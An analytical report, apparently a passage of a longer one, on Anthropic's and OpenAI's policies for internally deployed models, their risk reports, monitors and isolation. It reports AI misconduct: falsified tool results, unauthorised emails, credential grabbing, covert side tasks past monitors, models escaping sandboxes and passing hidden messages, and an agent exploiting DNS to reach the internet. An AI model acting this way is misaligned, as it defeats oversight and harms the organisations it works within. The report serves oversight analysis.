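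By then, the model was already on sale, and Anthropic had used it internally before release. The public argument for its safety therefore came after both internal and external deployment. Version 2.2 would have set an earlier deadline if Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion.

### What the sabotage report argued

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, without being told to, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report leaves out cases where a person's harmful intentions are central, so it does not address an employee misusing the model.

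The argument centres on internal use. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 more than any other model, for research, model training, security and safeguards, and it sometimes worked without a human operator. Anthropic thought that a substantial part of the total sabotage risk came from this use, partly because a model gets its most powerful permissions inside the company first. Six of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined involve the model's use within the company, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. The other two concern rival developers and governments.

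The first of Anthropic's four claims about the model is that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Earlier Claude models had been used very widely without signs of such goals. To check whether the training tasks might reward seeking power, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task from 0 to 100. No rating exceeded 18, though the check failed to run on a small minority of tasks.

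Its second claim is that a broad alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistent goals. The assessment did find smaller problems. The model sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, falsified the results of tools that had failed, and was aggressive in acquiring login credentials during internal trials. Anthropic attributed most of this to the model being too eager to finish assigned work. It was less sure that it had found every narrow situation in which the model might behave badly.

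The third claim is that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from the assessment. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly be caught over many attempts. It also cited trials of its auditing methods on models that staff had deliberately made to misbehave. In one, an automated auditor identified the strange behaviour in seven of ten cases without human help. But most of these trials used weaker models, and Anthropic said its biggest challenge was that a model might recognise a test and behave differently.

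Finally, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was too limited to carry out an ambitious plan under the company's safeguards. Without writing out its reasoning, the model could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person roughly three minutes. Any more complicated reasoning would probably leave readable traces. The safeguards included automated review of coding sessions, human review of changes to shared code and controls on the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitors did not cover every internal use and that it had not tested them end to end.

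Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but gave no probability. It had reached much the same conclusion about the weaker Opus 4 and 4.1, so readers cannot tell whether it thought the risk had risen.

Anthropic was more precise about what would undermine its argument. One example was putting a newly fine-tuned model into wide use, "including internally", without a fresh alignment audit. Small-scale use before the audit was acceptable if someone supervised any actions with real-world effects. Another example was a critical safety or security research function in which models did nearly all the important work without routine close review by an expert. A third was a risky setting in which fewer than 25 technical employees could see what the model was doing. These conditions are more specific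 about internal use than anything in versions 2.0 to 2.2, but Anthropic offered them as reasons to reconsider its conclusion and did not promise to stop using a model if one occurred.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy and agreed about the level of risk, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, which could have missed problems if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when its staff began using the model, and would not have it for a model it did not release.

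### The argument over the staff survey

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's decision to go ahead on the basis of an employee survey. He agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 and thought other companies' systems were worse, but he objected that Anthropic's procedure no longer produced the answer. In the second part of the review, he wrote that the procedure was "not on track to reliably get the right answer on Opus 5".

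Even if Anthropic had chosen the sixteen respondents at random, a unanimous "no" from so few people would be statistically compatible with about one employee in six thinking "yes". The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging, and a "yes" would have triggered formal obligations for their employer. Their estimates of how much the model helped them varied more than twentyfold. Some of that variation presumably reflects different kinds of work, but it also suggests that people's impressions of a model are imprecise.

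Still, AI R&D-4 is defined by a job at Anthropic, so the people who do or supervise that job are natural judges of whether a model could take it over. Anthropic argued that the level requires reliable work over long periods, which is much more than success on most of a junior researcher's short tasks, and said it might build longer tests. It also pointed out that it already relied on expert judgment for other dangers, for example when specialists probe a model's knowledge of biology. Those specialists, though, at least try to get the dangerous result out of the model, whereas an opinion survey involves no such attempt.

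Anthropic's stronger answer was the sabotage report, written so that compliance would not depend on a subjective ruling. This largely works for the requirements at AI R&D-4. Although Anthropic discusses the ruling in terms of "ASL-4", under version 2.2 AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and an affirmative case, which the report was meant to match. Wrongly ruling that the model had not reached AI R&D-4 would therefore have changed little except the timing.

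The report still reproduced the survey's results, however, as evidence for the fourth claim, that the model had limited ability to carry out long tasks. The survey also supported a separate conclusion about the danger of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic judged the model's capabilities, and therefore the risk, primarily from the same 16 people's answers. A report about sabotage would not correct any mistake they made, because a model can speed up research dangerously without sabotaging anything.

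Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the report. It had not placed any model at AI R&D-4, so the duty to make an affirmative case never formally took effect.

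## Anthropic's policy since February 2026: reporting on internally deployed models

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer ties each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. Instead, Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports that assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it is going ahead with them. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for its safety and security work. Anthropic recommends safeguards for every leading developer at each threshold, but says in the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

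Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only as labels for its current protections. For future models, the company found a list of specific controls "overly rigid", and it now sets out what a developer should be able to argue. For example, the developer of a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage should make a strong argument that the model won't. The argument might rely on monitoring, limited permissions or evidence about how the model tends to behave.

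### Which internal models the reports cover

A Risk Report is due every three to six months and must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report.

Anthropic must always cover models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but it does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". If researchers chose the experiments and a thousand copies of a model ran them, the company could reasonably say that the research wasn't fully autonomous. It would then have to cover the model only if it judged the risks to be significantly greater than before. The test for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons. If a model were much more useful to an amateur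 who wanted to make a known poison, but no better at research or sabotage, Anthropic could leave it out until release.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a new analysis applies only if an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model the company has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report or a system card. An internal model could therefore be much riskier than any in the last Risk Report and still need no separate analysis, if a recent system card had covered a similar model.

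The full Risk Report must also cover decisions made between reports to deploy such models internally. Anthropic has to describe how it made each decision and say whether the decision still seems reasonable given anything it has learned since.

For example, a report published on 1 March might cover the models in use on 1 February. If staff start using a new model on 10 February, and Anthropic determines on 1 April that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, the analysis is due by 1 May, eighty days after staff started using the model. The look back at the decision is due by 1 September. If Anthropic took longer to make its determination, the analysis would be due later.

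### Who approves

Anthropic's experts write the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate for any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body.

The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This requirement makes it harder for two executives to justify a risky model by pointing to a competitor.

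None of this necessarily happens before staff start using a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but Anthropic does not say which internal uses are relevant. In practice, Anthropic also has a review process before internal deployment, described in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must also either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. The August report describes automated monitoring of internal use, isolated environments for training and testing, human review of code changes, and classifiers that can block a model's actions. Anthropic can weaken any of these, but it would generally have to disclose a noteworthy change in the next report, and it says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly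 increase risk.

### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

| Measure | Status | What Anthropic has undertaken |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report that covers the riskiest internal models | Promise | Publish one every three to six months |
| Analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | Promise | Publish within 30 days of the determination |
| Review of past decisions to deploy internally | Promise | Include it in the next Risk Report |
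| Logging and analysing all critical AI development work | Goal | Pursue it and grade progress publicly |
| Strong argument that models will not commit sabotage | Recommendation | Expects to meet it, without a guarantee |
| Internal usage policy that binds even the chief executive | Recommendation | Discuss in Risk Reports, as relevant, whether it meets the standard |

Anthropic writes that "we will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, in which it would collect logs of all critical development activities in one place and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude. However, Anthropic explains in a footnote that this part of the policy only summarises plans set out elsewhere, and it calls its Roadmap goals "not hard commitments".

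If Anthropic reaches this goal, it should be more likely to notice an agent that tampers with training data or an employee who misuses a model. A weakness of the method is that it would rely on AI to check other AI.

The recommendation on usage rules would restrict people directly. It aims to prevent even insiders with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe with a model that can automate research. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the controls this would require.

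A goal can still have some effect even if it isn't a promise. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined by 1 January 2027. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so this is better evidence that the Roadmap motivates staff than that it holds the company to account.

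### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Apart from the changes to the research-automation threshold, the most important revisions for internal use concern who can check a Risk Report and how recent its contents must be.

Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report, whether or not a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval of the reviewers it chooses.

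Version 3.4 loosened several requirements. A report now covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can leave out a model that staff started using after that date. Anthropic wanted to avoid adding last-minute developments to a document it holds to a higher standard than its system cards. The company also no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic argued that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew.

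The same revision lets different outside reviewers read different sections, as long as at least one reviewer reads each section. This makes it easier to find suitable experts, but also means that no outsider has to judge the whole argument. The revision is stricter about redactions. Anthropic must now disclose that it has made them, which it says it already did in its first report.

When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

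### The first two Risk Reports

The first Risk Report, in February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

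METR changed its mind because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked whether AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which had become the main question by November.

Anthropic published the second report on 14 August. It covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk*, 2026). Anthropic claimed that misaligned models were less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use.

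In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blogger thought it was less confident in that rating because its models had reached the limits of its best task-based tests.

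METR published separate reviews of these two parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Those terms would not satisfy the policy's rules for a formal external review, under which reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like. No formal review was due at the time, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model met the research-automation threshold. The Trust could have requested one but had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recommended requesting one next time.

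### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated research. It interviewed staff and saw forecasts for a future model and data on training runs, computing power and unreleased models. On 5 November, it published the review together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

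The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but he thinks that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. Outsiders who judged progress by product launches could easily have missed the acceleration.

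The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

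METR's other document that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered what Anthropic had said in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report described the speed-up differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied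 a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate as its best guess. But the gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and the public version gave readers little idea of how close to the threshold the company thought it was.

METR's estimate alone does not establish that Anthropic had reached the threshold. Anthropic's test concerns AI capabilities as a whole, while METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, where models may be improving faster than on messier work. METR's comparison period might also differ from the one Anthropic's definition requires. However, Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of a doubling.

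In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She estimated that AI would have to make research staff about ten times as productive to produce such an acceleration, and noted that staff at Anthropic informally reported a twelvefold gain. The similarity of the two figures gives her conclusion some support, but her estimate depends on a simple model of how research works, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

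### The November determination

Anthropic changed its position within days. In an amended prospectus for investors, filed on 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

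The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. An expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop training, withdraw a model from staff or adopt the recommended usage policy. It also did not trigger the 30-day deadline, which depends on the risks of a model already in internal use. In its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the safety standards it recommends for that level. Anthropic's separate promises to delay development depend on what competitors are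 doing.

The main new obligation may be external review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

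A reviewer must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and good reasons to be candid. Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. It may withhold information from the reviewer only for legal reasons. The reviewer then assesses the argument and the redactions, judges whether the information is adequate, and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

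It is unclear whether the November determination makes this review mandatory. Anthropic defines a model as "highly capable" if that particular model crosses the threshold, but it based its determination on future models and the company's overall progress. If the next Risk Report covers only Mythos 5.2 and similar models, Anthropic could argue that none of them is highly capable. That would satisfy the rule's wording but would be hard to reconcile with its purpose, since Anthropic would have declared that AI was dramatically accelerating its research and then exempted the models responsible for that acceleration from review.

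The redaction test also depends on judgment, but any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can find that a report meets it. The 200 or more employees who see the unredacted version can also object. If Anthropic redacts the next Risk Report as heavily as METR's assessment was, it will be hard to deny that the redactions are significant.

A deeper problem is that Anthropic must obtain an external review only after it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. In August, outsiders could have been most useful in judging whether the model had crossed it. METR examined that question in a review that appeared nearly twelve weeks after the Risk Report. Under the policy, only a request from the Trust could have forced Anthropic to seek such a review.

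The reports may now matter more to the public. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. During such a pause, a powerful model could remain in internal use without the system card that normally accompanies a release.

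### Whether reporting replaced restraint

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the most persistent critics of the rewrite, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

The November case supports much of this criticism. At a similar threshold, the 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to prevent theft by states. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its new threshold, the current policy required little more than a fuller explanation in a later report. Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for investors, because the policy sets no deadline for telling the public that it has met a threshold.

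Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It also thinks that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards much more capable models will need, so detailed promises made years ahead could be the wrong ones.

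An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old promises were never as firm as many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair point about the text, but a company that wants to drop a promise to pause has to do so openly and take the criticism. The new policy lets Anthropic continue without revising it.

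The new approach has also produced information that the old one did not guarantee. In 2026, the public learned about Model 2 while it was unreleased, and METR compared the August report with private data and publicly corrected the impression the report gave. METR could do this only because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access.

The argument from competition is strongest against a unilateral pause, which could cause Anthropic to fall behind the frontier. It is weaker against the recommended limits on insiders. Controls that stop a chief executive from misusing a model would take some engineering work and might slow a few projects, but the company could keep building models. Anthropic could promise those controls whatever its competitors do, and its stated reasons do not explain why it only recommends them.

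## OpenAI's safeguards for large-scale internal deployment

Anthropic now mostly recommends safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI requires them in one case. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI added this rule in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

### What the 2023 beta allowed

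In the beta, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It scored each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before it replaced them.

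Neither limit clearly applied to employees' use of a model. In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as ways of "releasing a technology for external impact" and development as "activities to enhance the technology". If a model still scored high in cybersecurity with its safeguards in place, an employee who used it to draft a contract would be neither releasing nor enhancing it. An engineer who had it write training code would arguably be enhancing the technology, but OpenAI allowed further development at that level.

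The security section came closest to setting a rule for staff. Once a model scored high without safeguards, OpenAI would harden its security, which "might require" limiting access to a named list of people and running the model only in restricted environments. Those steps would have greatly reduced internal use, but OpenAI listed them only as possibilities and meant them to prevent theft.

OpenAI had considered that a model might manipulate its employees. A sample scorecard with invented results included a hypothetical test in which OpenAI would instruct an internal version of ChatGPT to hide malicious code in its answers, then check whether any employee ran it. In another hypothetical test, the model tried to persuade staff to copy its weights to a new location. OpenAI used these examples to illustrate how it might measure persuasion and did not attach any rule about internal use to them.

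### Which internal systems version 2 covers

In section 3.2 of version 2, OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risks. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". OpenAI therefore no longer uses "deployment" to mean only release in this version.

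Under this wording, a model that employees could only chat with, and that OpenAI never planned to release, would match neither example, though this gap matters little now that frontier models routinely work as agents. Deciding what counts as a substantial advance is a bigger problem. If OpenAI trained a series of internal agents, each slightly better than the last, it could say that none of them qualified. OpenAI partly guards against this by also covering incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

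OpenAI's framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer apply. Giving an internal agent permission to edit training code would seem to qualify. However, OpenAI's examples (allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding major features) mainly concern outside users.

Section 4.4, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", covers only models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. The specific rules for models at High are in a table of risks and safeguards.

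| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

In the last row, the only safeguards OpenAI lists for a model that reaches High in self-improvement are security controls. A model reaches that level by being as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very capable engineering assistant. The lack of other safeguards is strange because OpenAI would probably use such a model heavily on the code and experiments behind its next model, where sabotage could do lasting damage.

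OpenAI also has a general rule that any covered system at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. Someone applying this rule to an internal research agent could conclude that security controls are enough, because in the table's self-improvement row OpenAI describes the associated risk as the start of an acceleration for which it must prepare, and doesn't mention sabotage. The rule could also be read as requiring more than the table does.

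### Why hacking ability is the trigger

According to OpenAI, a model that could escape its sandbox (an isolated environment) and evade monitoring could undermine the tracking of every other risk. For example, test results showing that a model knows little about biological weapons are much less reliable if the model could have altered them.

This is a good reason to put cybersecurity first. It also suggests a defence of the self-improvement row, because a model that is good at research but bad at hacking should stay inside its sandbox.

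A research agent could get around that defence without breaking out of anything if its job includes editing the company's code. It could propose a change that slightly weakens a monitor, and a tired reviewer might approve it. OpenAI knew of this possibility, since it lists "Undermining Safeguards" among the abilities it studies without setting thresholds, and one of its examples is a model planting vulnerabilities in safeguards code.

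OpenAI described a measure that could have reduced the imbalance. In its entry on long-range autonomy, another ability without a threshold, it suggested requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, including biology and self-improvement. But OpenAI listed the idea in a column headed "Potential response", so it is hard to read as a promise.

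Zach Stein-Perlman noticed the dependence on cybersecurity when version 2 came out, and wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that he was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. His concern matters more because the table ties its only explicit requirement for misalignment safeguards at High to the cyber threshold. If OpenAI sets that threshold too high, or its tests underestimate a model, the requirement also takes effect too late.

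The cyber row is also ambiguous. OpenAI says that the danger to its monitoring arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, but it does not repeat this condition where it lists the required safeguards. On a strict reading, any model with High cyber ability requires the safeguards, but on a looser one, OpenAI could use such a model throughout the company without them if it judged that the model could not act alone for long. That judgment would be difficult to check, because version 2 sets no threshold for long-range autonomy.

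When OpenAI required internal safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, it cited both the model's cyber abilities and its autonomy. Astra therefore met the condition on either reading, so its case did not settle which reading is correct. The model was also above the High level in cybersecurity.

### How large is large-scale?

OpenAI does not define "large-scale" in version 2. The term could refer to the number of employees, the number of agents, the computing power they use or how much of the company's infrastructure they can reach. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model, but OpenAI gives it no test for when internal use is large enough to require misalignment safeguards.

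A practical reason to exempt small-scale use is that staff have to try a model to learn how it behaves, and some safeguards can only be tested on a working model. A company that required a finished safety argument before anyone used the model would struggle to gather the evidence for that argument.

But small-scale use can already go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the findings to build new tests. This supports starting small, since the company found the problems before more people relied on the model. But a clause limited to large-scale use would probably not have required the pause.

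### What would count as adequate safeguards

In Appendix C.2, OpenAI lists five claims it could use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Its safeguards are sufficient if one or more of these claims address every plausible route to harm it knows of.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI might use |
|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a harmful plan by itself | Poor results on tests of long-range autonomy |
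| The model applies human values in new situations | Testers fail to provoke deception or other harmful acts; earlier use shows no significant failures |
| The model follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Consistent behaviour in large-scale use or realistic tests |
| People and other AI systems catch harmful actions in time | Monitors detect an agent deliberately trained to be hostile, or a tester pretending to be one |
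| The system gives the model no means of causing harm | Testers fail to break the restrictions; the model fails even against deliberately weaker versions |

The claims about autonomy and system design are attractive because they don't depend on the model's goals. They are also the hardest to maintain as a model becomes more useful, because an agent that can finish a week's work alone will probably pass a test of autonomy, and an agent that needs the internet and the company's source code can't be cut off from them.

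OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour or on oversight. Good behaviour is hard to establish if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Oversight is easier to test, because a tester can act as a hostile agent and see whether the monitors notice. The test is still limited by how well the tester imitates a hostile model, and a real one might find a method the tester did not think of.

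Read literally, "one or more" would let OpenAI base its whole argument on evidence that a model behaves well, without any monitoring. OpenAI asks for monitors with "high recall", meaning they catch a large share of harmful actions, but it sets no minimum detection rate. A monitor that catches 99.9% of harmful actions would justify much more access than one that catches 90%. The company describes the whole list as illustrative and says many of the techniques need more research. Stein-Perlman considered the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

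### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can act without the group's participation. Members serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

When OpenAI keeps a model inside the company, oversight depends largely on whether the committee knows there is a decision to review. In the beta, OpenAI planned to send the board a monthly report on risk levels, whether or not a launch was coming. Version 2 gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so someone outside the leadership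 could at least raise an objection.

Version 2 also contains an exception that is poorly suited to internal use. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that category. It must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. The exception makes some sense for misuse, because an attacker could use the other company's model instead, but little sense for a misaligned agent inside OpenAI, whose ability to tamper with the company's systems doesn't depend on what a competitor has released. OpenAI does not exclude internal safeguards from the exception, although the condition about overall risk should make it difficult to apply to them.

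### What OpenAI does now

An incident in July 2026 came close to the danger in the cyber row. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to be separate left each other messages in an internal service for managing software packages and used the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

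Because this was a test, the rule on large-scale internal deployment would probably not have applied, even if OpenAI had already rated the model High. The company has since tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, which it described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

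In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

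A fast shutdown switch helps only once someone decides to use it, as an incident on 20 September shows. An agent training on search tasks exploited a DNS misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model outside isolation, such as in the staff version of ChatGPT. The model may then have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and tests the model's alignment before it happens. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see what the new model would do. Employees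 who use Codex must generally turn on a feature that sends risky actions to them for review.

These practices go well beyond the written rules for models at High.

| Matter | Written in version 2 | Practice described in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of staff use | Misalignment safeguards if the model is High in cybersecurity and the use is large-scale | Safety review before any model leaves isolation |
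| Misuse by employees | Misuse safeguards tied to external deployment | Same cyber and biology filters as in the public version |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard among several | Covers all internal use in which a frontier model has tools |
| Isolation | One possible safeguard among several | No internet connection during frontier training |
| Stopping a research model | No time limit | Within 35 seconds of an order |

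The November arrangements would largely correct the imbalance between the three categories. An assistant that was excellent at research but poor at hacking would still have to pass a review before staff could use it in their daily work. An employee who asked a model for help with a biological weapon would face the same filters as a customer.

They also replace the vague idea of scale with a clearer test of whether the model is still in isolation. OpenAI once had ten thousand agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and it counts this as research even though few internal uses could involve more agents. Isolation is a sensible criterion because it determines what a model can damage, but the July incident shows that a model can leave isolation without anyone's permission.

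The main reservation is that OpenAI has described its current safeguards but has not committed in its framework to keeping them. It could drop the safety review or monitor fewer uses without breaking any rule in version 2, and doing so would save money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also loosely defined. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check decisions at each stage, which leaves open how often it does.

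### The missing version 3

By early December 2026, the revision of the framework that OpenAI had announced in August did not appear to have come out.

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But when it placed Astra at that level on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its current framework.

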